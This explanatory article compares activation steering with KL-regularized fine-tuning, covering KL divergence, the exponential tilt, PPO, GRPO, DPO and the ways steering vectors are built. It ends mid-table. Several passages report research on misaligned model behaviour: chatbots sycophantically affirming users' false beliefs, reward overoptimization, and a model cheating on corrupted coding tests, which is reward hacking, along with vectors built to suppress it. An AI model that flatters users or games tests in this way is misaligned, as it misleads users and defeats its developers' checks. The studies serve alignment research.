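# Activation steering and KL-regularized fine-tuning compared

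## What activation steering and KL-regularized fine-tuning change in a model

Activation steering and KL-regularized fine-tuning both change how a trained language model behaves. Steering edits the numbers the model computes while it processes text, without changing its weights. KL-regularized fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty that grows as its output probabilities move away from their starting values. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Developers use both methods for similar purposes, such as making a chatbot more truthful or less prone to flattery.

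The base model, written p0, is the model before either intervention. It is often already a finished chatbot, although many papers reserve the word "base" for a model that has only learned to predict raw text.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the vocabulary size at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole response.

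A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the only possible continuations are "Yes" with a logit of 2.2 and "No" with a logit of 0, softmax gives "Yes" a probability of about 0.9 and "No" about 0.1. Adding 5 to both logits doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

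The model computes its logits through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector, called the activation, for every input token. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. Each layer adds its contribution to the vector it receives and passes the sum to the next layer, so anything inserted at one layer can affect all the later ones. The model then computes the logit of each possible next token as the inner product of the last activation and that token's vector.

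The weights, or parameters, are the stored numbers that determine what each layer does with its input. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They stay the same from prompt to prompt, while activations are computed during each run and differ with every text. To update the weights, a training program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss on a small batch of examples would respond to a slight change in each weight. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. Freezing the weights means skipping this update. A frozen model still computes new activations for every prompt, and steering acts on those activations.

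### KL divergence, and why its order matters

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a changed model p and the base model p0 it is

KL(p ‖ p0) = Σ p(y) · ln[ p(y) / p0(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false statement 90% of the time and corrects it 10% of the time, and an intervention changes this to 50–50. If p0 is the original distribution and p is the new one, then KL(p ‖ p0) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. With the arguments swapped, KL(p0 ‖ p) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

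The two numbers differ because the formula weights each outcome by its probability under whichever distribution comes first. The gap can be much wider. If the changed model never agrees, KL(p ‖ p0) is ln 10, about 2.3 nats, while KL(p0 ‖ p) is infinite because the base model often agrees and the changed model gives agreement zero probability.

KL-regularized fine-tuning normally puts the changed model first in the KL divergence, and values computed in the opposite order are not comparable. This order heavily penalizes text that the base model would hardly ever have written, but is fairly mild when the model stops producing something it used to write. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tried both orders in reinforcement learning on mathematics with the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Putting the changed model first worked better, probably because the opposite order kept the outputs more varied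 than mathematical reasoning needs. This result shows that the order matters, but one model on one kind of task hardly settles which order is best in general.

### The two interventions

Steering adds a vector to the activations at one or more layers while the model runs, changing an activation a to a + s·v, where v is the steering vector and s is the steering strength. The vector points in a direction associated with a behavior, and the simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activations on counterexamples from the average activations on examples. A positive s strengthens the behavior, a negative s weakens it, and s = 0 restores the base model exactly. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) consider this reversibility one of steering's main advantages and rate fine-tuning as hard to undo, though a developer who keeps the old weights can always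 reload them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, across 67 behaviors in three models, steering one behavior commonly shifted others.

KL-regularized fine-tuning starts from a reward, a number that scores a response to a prompt. The model writes responses, a program scores them, and training updates the weights to maximize

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p0).

The KL coefficient β sets the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of divergence from the base model. At β = 0.1, moving another nat away is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than 0.1. The ideal solution is an exponential tilt, which multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model where the reward is still informative and the language still fluent, and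 it limits the size of the updates.

The reward needs safeguards because it is usually a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In Zhao's example, raters prefer a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. Their choice does not show how much they valued caution or brevity, so the reward model has to infer the balance from other comparisons. Its scores for responses unlike any that people compared are extrapolations.

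Many experiments that compare steering with "fine-tuning" used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For an input x, the layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx, so the correction depends on the input, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same thing every time. Even at rank 1, where BAx always lies along a single line, its size and sign vary with x. LoRA limits which parameters training can change but doesn't set the objective, so a developer can use it with a reward and a KL penalty, or to imitate example answers. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering on 11 tasks with rank-1 LoRA trained by supervised fine-tuning on example completions. Because that objective is different, such results bear only indirectly on KL-regularized fine-tuning.

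### A chatbot that agrees too readily

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe, even when they are wrong. For example, a user writes "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and the chatbot confirms X even though it is false. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a stated opinion enters the activation of the prompt's last token at an early stage, through a small set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens). Disabling those heads cut sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact.

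In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for sycophancy from 450 multiple-choice items. Each item gave a user's biography and opinion, then a question with one answer that agreed with the user and one that did not. The vector was the average activation on the agreeing answers minus the average on the others. They added it at every token, at one layer in each of three open chat models, with strengths measured in standard deviations of the activations along the vector. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the models' answers to 20 open-ended prompts for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100.

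| Model | s = −3 | s = 0 | s = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

Steering easily made two of the three models more sycophantic. The evidence that it can reduce sycophancy, which is what a developer would want, is weaker. Only OLMo 3's 11-point fall is clearly distinguishable from noise; the falls of 6.2 points for SmolLM3 and 5.2 for Tülu 3 are less than twice their standard errors. Coherence ratings changed by no more than 3 points in any of these runs, so the vector did not make the text incoherent.

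With KL-regularized fine-tuning, the developer would score answers for correctness and helpfulness and train on that reward. The result depends on which answers the reward model actually scores highly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that, for the optimal solution of the KL-regularized objective, sycophancy rises exactly when agreement is positively correlated with the exponential reward weight among the base model's responses. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large value in their formulas means a weak penalty.) They also took prompts containing a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

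They then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreeing answers tended to score higher and fell on the rest. This tests the effect of training only indirectly, because it selects answers without updating any weights. However, a checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its supervised predecessor. They propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. The smallest effective penalty only stops training from adding sycophancy, and a larger one would be needed to reduce it below the base model's level. The method also requires a reliable detector of agreement, since a model trained against a noisy one may learn to exploit its mistakes.

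Preference training adds less sycophancy than its reputation suggests, at least in small open models. Yang and colleagues followed three models through successive training stages on three benchmarks. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After the preceding supervised stage, sycophancy was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. The preference stages used direct preference optimization (DPO) or a related method. DPO learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and its loss derives from the KL-regularized objective. These results are consistent with the theorem of Shapira and colleagues, who give a condition for amplification but do not claim that every reward meets it. If most of the sycophancy is already in the base model, a KL penalty for moving away from that model also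 discourages removing the sycophancy.

### Three questions for the comparison

The two methods can be compared by how much behavior changes per unit of distance from the base model. A larger steering coefficient s or a smaller KL weight β will usually produce a larger change, so comparing one steered model with one fine-tuned model is not very informative unless both distances are known. The limits that developers already set are not directly comparable, because the KL penalty in training constrains the output distribution, while the cap on the length of s·v in steering constrains the activations. The effect of a steering edit on the output depends on how the remaining layers process it.

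Edits of equal length can change a model's predictions by very different amounts. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show that for a small edit just before the logits, the KL divergence at that token is about half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the base model's probabilities. An edit that raises every logit by the same amount, for example, causes no KL divergence, however long it is. The differences are extreme deeper inside the network. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, ranked directions in GPT-2 Small by how strongly a small edit moves the prediction. For edits of equal length, the KL divergence falls by a factor of more than a million within the first few hundred directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that about 86–94% of a random edit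 has no visible effect on the output.

In the special case of edits just before the logits, Entesari and colleagues prove an upper bound on the KL divergence per token that grows with the square of the vector's length. The bound assumes the worst possible direction, so the actual KL divergence may be far lower. A small KL divergence doesn't imply a small change in activations, because a large change can lie in directions that barely affect the output. A fair comparison has to measure KL divergence for the steered model too, and state whether the text used for the measurement came from the changed model or the base model.

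Reward overoptimization means pushing an imperfect proxy reward so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Fine-tuning on a reward carries this risk. Steering can too: subtracting two averages maximizes nothing, but a developer who tries ten strengths and keeps the one with the best judge score is mildly optimizing that score. A steering vector trained to raise a reward carries more risk. In the running example, a chatbot that contradicts everyone would score very well for low sycophancy but would be useless to users who are right.

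Steering can do more damage on prompts unlike those used to build the vector. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model that agreed with false claims 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it addressed the model as an expert. A vector built from the casual prompts reduced agreement with correct statements of hard facts by only 3% on casual prompts, but by 30% on neutral ones. The model was hardly ever sycophantic on the neutral prompts, and the vector removed correct agreement instead. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee against the same kind of failure, because training averages it over the training prompts and nothing in the objective directly holds the model near the base model on other prompts.

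## Training with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective of KL-regularized fine-tuning is

J(p) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p0),

where E averages over the responses y that p writes and r(y) is the reward. Training averages J over many prompts, but each prompt has its own optimum.

With β at zero, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Even a perfect reward would not prevent it, because putting any probability on a second-best response lowers the expected reward. The KL penalty leads to a different optimum, which has an exact formula.

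### Deriving the exponential tilt

Since KL(p ‖ p0) is itself an average over responses from p, the objective is a single average:

J(p) = E[ r(y) − β ln( p(y) / p0(y) ) ].

Writing r(y) as β ln exp(r(y)/β) moves the reward inside the logarithm:

J(p) = −β E[ ln( p(y) / (p0(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ) ].

The denominator p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

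p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting Z · p*(y) in place of the denominator gives

J(p) = β ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p*, so the exponential tilt p* is the unique optimum. Its objective value is β ln Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result the same way.

For any two responses a and b, the formula implies

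p*(a)/p*(b) = p0(a)/p0(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero. Softmax gives every response some probability, but a response with a probability of one in a trillion needs an enormous increase before it is likely to be sampled.

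### A base model that succeeds 20% of the time

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and success earns reward 1 and failure 0. The tilt multiplies the weight of every success by exp(1/β), so the new success rate is

0.2 · exp(1/β) / (0.8 + 0.2 · exp(1/β)).

| β | Success rate | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
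| 0.25 | 93% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

The first 20 points of improvement add 0.11 nats of KL divergence, and the next 25 add 0.36. The divergence can't exceed ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, which it reaches when the model always succeeds but keeps the base model's mix of successful answers.

These figures also limit every other method. No model can score higher on J at β = 1 than the tilt does, so no model with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats can succeed more than 40% of the time. This includes steered models, as long as the KL is sequence KL on the same prompt.

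Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that, with 0/1 rewards, the log-odds of success rise by 1/β on every prompt. At β = 1, this multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises an 80% success rate to 92% but a 0.1% success rate to only 0.27%.

### The tilt one token at a time

To find the tilt's probability for the next token, add up p* over all responses that continue with that token. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give the result:

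p*(token | text so far) ∝ p0(token | text so far) · E0[exp(r/β)],

where E0 averages over the ways the base model might finish the response after that token. For a 0/1 reward, E0[exp(r/β)] is 1 + c · (exp(1/β) − 1), where c is the chance that such a continuation succeeds. A token therefore gains probability when its continuations succeed more often than those of its rivals.

In the 20% example, suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability, and the base model then succeeds 40% of the time after A and never after B. At β = 1, the tilt raises the probability of A from 50% to 63% and success after A from 40% to 64%, so overall success is again 40%. The first token contributes 0.033 nats of KL and the rest of the response 0.076, for the same total of 0.11. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states that, in general, penalizing each token's KL is equivalent to penalizing the KL of the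 whole response, provided that later tokens count as much as earlier ones.

The formula can be applied without changing the base model's weights. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to predict the distribution of rewards that the base model's continuations would earn, and used its predictions to adjust the base model's token probabilities during generation. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter network guided a 70-billion-parameter model. The predicted distribution does not depend on β, so a developer can change β after training, much as they can change the strength of a steering vector.

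### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and normalizes the result. The tilt has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues interpret p0 as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and p* as the posterior. In the 20% example, the prior odds of success are 1 to 4. At β = 1, the reward acts like evidence that is 2.7 times as likely under success as under failure, and at β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4. Training is then a form of variational inference, which means searching the distributions the network can express for one close to the posterior.

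The reward is literally evidence when it is a log probability. If r(y) is the log of the probability that y is inoffensive, tilting the base model by r at β = 1 gives exactly the base model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. A typical reward model's score doesn't have this meaning, so calling it evidence is closer to an analogy.

Korbak and colleagues value the interpretation mainly because it separates two mistakes a developer can make, defining the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. If a reward model scores agreement above correction, sycophancy is part of the target, and better optimization would only reproduce it more accurately.

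They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Their evidence is that maximizing reward without a KL term produces degenerate text, while methods that approach a target distribution without maximizing reward work well. The first point looks weaker now that several reasoning models have been trained successfully without the penalty. They concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

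### The training loop

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a KL penalty to train GPT-2 to write happier or more descriptive prose and to summarize articles. Today's procedure is similar:

1. The current model writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model, another language model acting as judge, or an automatic answer checker scores each response.
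3. A frozen copy of the base model computes the probability of each token in those responses, and the program estimates the KL divergence by comparing them with the current model's probabilities.
4. The program updates the weights to make tokens from better-than-expected responses more likely and those from worse ones less likely, while the penalty pulls the probabilities back toward the base model's.
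5. The developer watches the average reward and the KL divergence, and the loop starts again.

The simplest KL estimate for a token is ln p(token) − ln p0(token). Suppose the current model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4, while the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The true KL divergence at this position is 0.19 nats, but the estimate is 0.69 if the model writes "Yes" and −0.56 if it writes "No". The estimate is right on average but very noisy.

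In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian chatbot with a KL penalty. They avoided this noise by computing the KL divergence at each position from the full next-token distributions, which added negligible computation. Another common estimate, K3, is p0/p − 1 − ln(p0/p). In the example, it gives 0.193 for "Yes" and 0.190 for "No".

### How PPO, GRPO and DPO apply the penalty

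Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues used, subtracts the penalty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score is added at the end of the response and the KL penalty is spread over its tokens. PPO also trains a second network to predict rewards, so that it can measure whether a response did better than expected.

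Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. It also adds the KL estimate directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the simple log-ratio estimate gives the correct gradient when it is part of the reward. Inside the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. K3, which GRPO usually puts in the loss, does restrain the model, but its average gradient at each token is that of the reversed divergence, KL(p0 ‖ p). Standard GRPO therefore does not quite optimize J.

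Shah and colleagues compared the two workable versions by training on competition mathematics with β = 0.05. For Qwen2.5-7B, putting the log-ratio in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, beat putting K3 in the loss by 6% (relative) on mathematics and by 19% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. These results don't show whether the correct gradient helps more on familiar or unfamiliar tasks.

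DPO starts from the tilt. Solving the tilt's formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln[p*(y)/p0(y)] + β ln Z.

When one subtracts the reward of a rejected answer from that of a preferred answer to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel. DPO puts the model being trained in place of p* and minimizes

−ln σ( β ln[p(preferred)/p0(preferred)] − β ln[p(rejected)/p0(rejected)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the reward difference into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. In its standard form DPO trains on stored pairs and samples nothing, so the loop never measures sequence KL. A developer who wants that number has to sample from the trained model.

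### Choosing β

β has no standard value, partly because a suitable value depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the base model's outputs, then used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reported the best human ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor results at 0 and 2. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 for grade-school mathematics.

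Researchers usually choose the KL coefficient by training with several values and comparing the results on a quality measure that was not part of the reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched starting values between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because those runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward. Such a search can still select a poor value if the quality measure shares the reward's flaws.

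Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, instead of fixing β, they set a target KL divergence, such as 6 nats for descriptive prose and 10 for happy prose. A controller then changed β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below.

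A controller that adapts the KL coefficient β during training can fail. In one PPO run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), β started at 0.05 and the model drifted far from its starting point. The growing penalty then outweighed the reward, which fell halfway through training. A simpler option is to stop training at a chosen KL threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping this way, a finding related to the work of Gao and colleagues on reward overoptimization.

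β can also vary by prompt. Matrenok and colleagues study sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily. They prove that rewarding at least one success in k attempts is equivalent to ordinary training with a larger β on easy prompts and a smaller one on hard prompts. With β = 1 and k = 4, their formula takes a prompt with 20% success to 39%, almost as far as the ordinary objective does. A prompt with 80% success stays near 80% instead of rising to 92%.

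A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee variety. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts and incur only a small KL penalty. If a model has many equally good answers and drops those that made up half of the probability, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. At β = 0.01, this reduces the reward by less than 0.007.

### Training without a penalty toward the base model

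Some widely used recipes have no KL term. The best known is *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and academic partners, which trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and raised its score on the 2024 AIME competition from near 0% to 50%. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO's objective in all of its reinforcement learning stages.

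Removing the KL penalty is safer in DAPO than it would be for a chatbot, because DAPO's reward comes from a program that checks whether the final answer is right, which leaves less to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. But there is little evidence that removing the penalty helps, since DAPO does not test the removal separately in its step-by-step list of improvements over GRPO.

Without the penalty, several other things slow the drift:

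- **Clipping.** PPO, GRPO and DAPO all compare the updated model with the version that wrote the current batch. Once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio in the direction the update favors, the objective stops rewarding further movement. DAPO sets these ratios at 0.8 and 1.28.
- **Small steps.** DAPO uses a learning rate of one millionth and makes 16 updates per batch of responses.
- **Lack of signal.** When all responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, their scores equal the group average and give no reason to change. DAPO discards such prompts.
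- **The end of training.** A developer can simply stop.

None of these pulls the model back toward p0. Clipping limits the change in each round, but the changes compound. At a ratio of 1.28 per round, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.85 in 18 rounds.

A KL penalty toward a recent version of the model has the same weakness. ARMOR, for example, resets the reference to the best model so far. Two exact tilts at β = 1, with a reset in between, take the 20% model to 40% and then to 65%, the same result as a single tilt at β = 0.5. Training reported as "KL regularization" may therefore not penalize distance from the base model at a fixed rate, so readers have to check which model the penalty is measured from.

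Removing every KL penalty can destabilize training. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO learned from sparse rewards when it had a penalty toward the version of the model that wrote the responses, but its error grew without the penalty. Those experiments trained models from scratch, so they are weak evidence about large pretrained models. Shah and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic game, using responses from versions of the model several updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with a penalty toward the base model with coefficient β = 0.005.

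### Why trained models fall short of the tilt

No one can compute the tilt directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. The network may also be unable to represent p* exactly, since it uses the same weights for every prompt.

Limited sampling matters most where success is rare. The tilt raises the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt. But if the base model succeeds on a prompt once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so training usually gets no signal from that prompt.

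Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to write text that a sentiment classifier rated as positive. They estimated the tilt's reward by sampling many continuations from the base model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, PPO's reward was well below the tilt's at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. The comparison was impractical at larger divergences because high-reward samples from the base model become too rare.

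More training may not always be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested methods on a path-finding task in which the base model had learned to pick the first step at random, so with five paths, for example, it would succeed 20% of the time. A policy-gradient method and a variant of DPO never did better than random choice, while Q♯, which estimates the tilt's next-token formula, came close to perfect accuracy.

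For a chatbot with a learned reward, the size of the gap is usually unknown. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) present a method that assumes a DPO-trained model follows the tilt. They acknowledge that this assumption is hard to verify because the true reward is unknown, and that whether it holds depends on the training settings.

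## Building a steering vector

In KL-regularized fine-tuning, the reward and β determine the target, the exponential tilt, before training starts. Steering has no such target, so a developer has to find a direction, then decide how to apply it, at which layers and tokens, and how strongly. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) divides the design of trained vectors similarly, into the form of the edit, the training objective, the location, and settings such as strength.

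### Averaging over contrasting examples

The standard recipe for a difference-in-means vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced it, and later papers often cite the 2024 conference version as Rimsky et al. The method starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the behavior and one that shows its opposite. Each question yields two prompts that differ only in their last token, the letter A or B. A program runs the model on both, records the activation at that letter, and averages the difference over N questions:

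v = (1/N) Σ [ a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposite letter) ].

The subtraction cancels much of what the two prompts share, and averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the noise. Computing the vector requires only forward passes, with no gradients. For Llama 2 7B Chat, this took under five minutes on one GPU, compared with ten minutes on two GPUs for supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

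A steering vector depends as much on the counterexamples as on the examples. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B coding tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. Using only 24 transcripts, they computed one direction from passages where the model cheated and another from passages where it declined to, each measured against the rest of the same transcript. The two directions were fairly similar (cosine similarity 0.35), probably because both kinds of passage tend to come late in the reasoning, just before the model acts. To remove this shared part, they normalized the directions and subtracted one from the other.

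The activation at an answer letter may not reliably predict what the model goes on to write. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat whether to keep quiet about a buried gold deposit and claim it. They appended the letter of the wealth-seeking answer and added a CAA vector for wealth-seeking, but the model still advised against claiming the gold. They report that such mismatches are common, especially when the appended answer is unethical.

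### Optimizing a vector on completions

A developer can instead choose the vector for its effect on the text, by freezing the weights and letting gradient descent adjust only v. Meek and colleagues collected 108 sentences in which the model committed to cheating, and paired each with six short statements declining to cheat. With p_v for the steered model and y_k for the tokens of a completion, the losses are

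wanted completion: L = −Σ ln p_v(y_k)
unwanted completion: L = −Σ ln(1 − p_v(y_k)),

and training minimizes the sum of max(0, L − λ)² over all completions, with λ = 5 nats. A wanted sentence therefore stops influencing the vector once its probability reaches e^−5, or about 0.7%. Without this cutoff, training could keep pushing on a few examples until the text became incoherent.

Optimized vectors can be hard to interpret. When Meek and colleagues decoded their vectors into tokens, the difference-in-means direction for cheating gave words such as "trick" and "disguise", while the optimized vectors gave mostly punctuation, numbers and unrelated words.

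Cao and colleagues proposed bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), which learns from pairs of complete responses to the same question. One response, T, shows the target behavior and the other, O, its opposite. Let

m(v) = β ln[ p_v(T)/p0(T) ] − β ln[ p_v(O)/p0(O) ].

Training minimizes −ln σ(d · m(d·v)), where d is randomly +1 or −1. When d = +1, this is the DPO loss, except that it trains a vector instead of the model's weights. When d = −1, training subtracts the vector and favors the opposite response, so the vector should work in both directions. As in DPO, β controls how far the steered model moves from the base model. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which puts β at 0.1, suggests that this limit makes BiPO unsuitable for drastic changes, such as making a chatbot keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

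### Training a vector on a reward

Reinforcement learning can also train a vector, with no example completions at all. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added a vector at the end of every layer, starting from frozen open models. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The updates changed only the vectors, so as to maximize

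E[r(y)], with y sampled from p_v.

A developer can subtract β · KL(p_v ‖ p0) from the training objective, as in fine-tuning. The training sets had 8,790 and 12,000 problems, far more than CAA needs, but the reward depends only on the final answers.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so training one vector per layer means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 8 billion. In most of the tests, the vectors performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning on the same reward, and *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result with an image generator. The method uses less storage and optimizer memory, but it still requires sampling responses, as fine-tuning on a reward does.

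Training settings don't carry over from fine-tuning to steering vectors. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) used a learning rate of 0.1 for vectors and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning in one of its distillation experiments, where a model learns from a teacher model. Using the same learning rate for both methods would probably make steering look less effective than it is.

### Policy Gradient Steering

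*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shortens reward training to a single gradient estimate. The method applies to any policy, meaning a network that turns an observation into probabilities over actions. A language model is a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token, but the experiments used small networks that navigate a grid or play chess or football.

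The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a small batch of trajectories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and score them with a reward for the new behavior.
2. For each action, compute the return G, the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later rewards discounted. Subtract a baseline b, such as the batch average.
3. Compute the gradient of the action's log probability with respect to the activation. It points in the direction that would make the action more likely.
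4. Average these gradients, weighted by how much better or worse than the baseline each action turned out:

v = average of ρ · (G − b) · ∇ ln p0(action | observation).

The factor ρ is 1 if the base policy produced the trajectories. If another policy produced them, ρ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action. This ratio only partly corrects for the difference between the policies. Ordinary policy-gradient training uses the same formula but takes gradients with respect to the weights.

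The strength comes from a KL budget ε. For small edits,

KL ≈ ½ s² · vᵀFv, so s = √(2ε / vᵀFv),

where the Fisher matrix F measures how sharply the action probabilities respond to changes in the activation. With ε = 0.1 and vᵀFv = 0.8, for example, s is 0.5. Poupart and colleagues put the base policy first in the KL divergence, but for small edits the two orders agree.

Policy Gradient Steering is closely related to KL-regularized training. At the base model, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero. The first gradient step on an added vector therefore points in the same direction whatever the KL weight β is. Policy Gradient Steering takes this step, with its length set by ε. To the same approximation, the most efficient direction per nat of KL divergence is F⁻¹v, which Poupart and colleagues leave for future work.

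The first test was a grid with two routes to a goal. The aim was to make the policy prefer the upper route, which it initially took 43% of the time. CAA had no useful effect (41%), while Policy Gradient Steering raised the rate to 82% and fine-tuning on the reward raised it to 86%. CAA fails because both routes start from the same square, where the network's activation is the same whichever route the agent then takes, so the difference between the activations is zero. Averaging over whole trajectories does give a nonzero vector, but it describes the squares reached after the choice. The gradients at the starting square still differ, because making "up" more likely requires a different change from making "down" more likely. CAA does work for many behaviors in language models, whose activations carry information about the preceding text.

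In further tests, every method was scaled to a KL divergence of roughly 0.1 nats per action. ReFT here is a learned low-rank edit to the activations.

| Method | Grid: upper route | Chess: gain in nats | Football: completed passes | Numbers stored for chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
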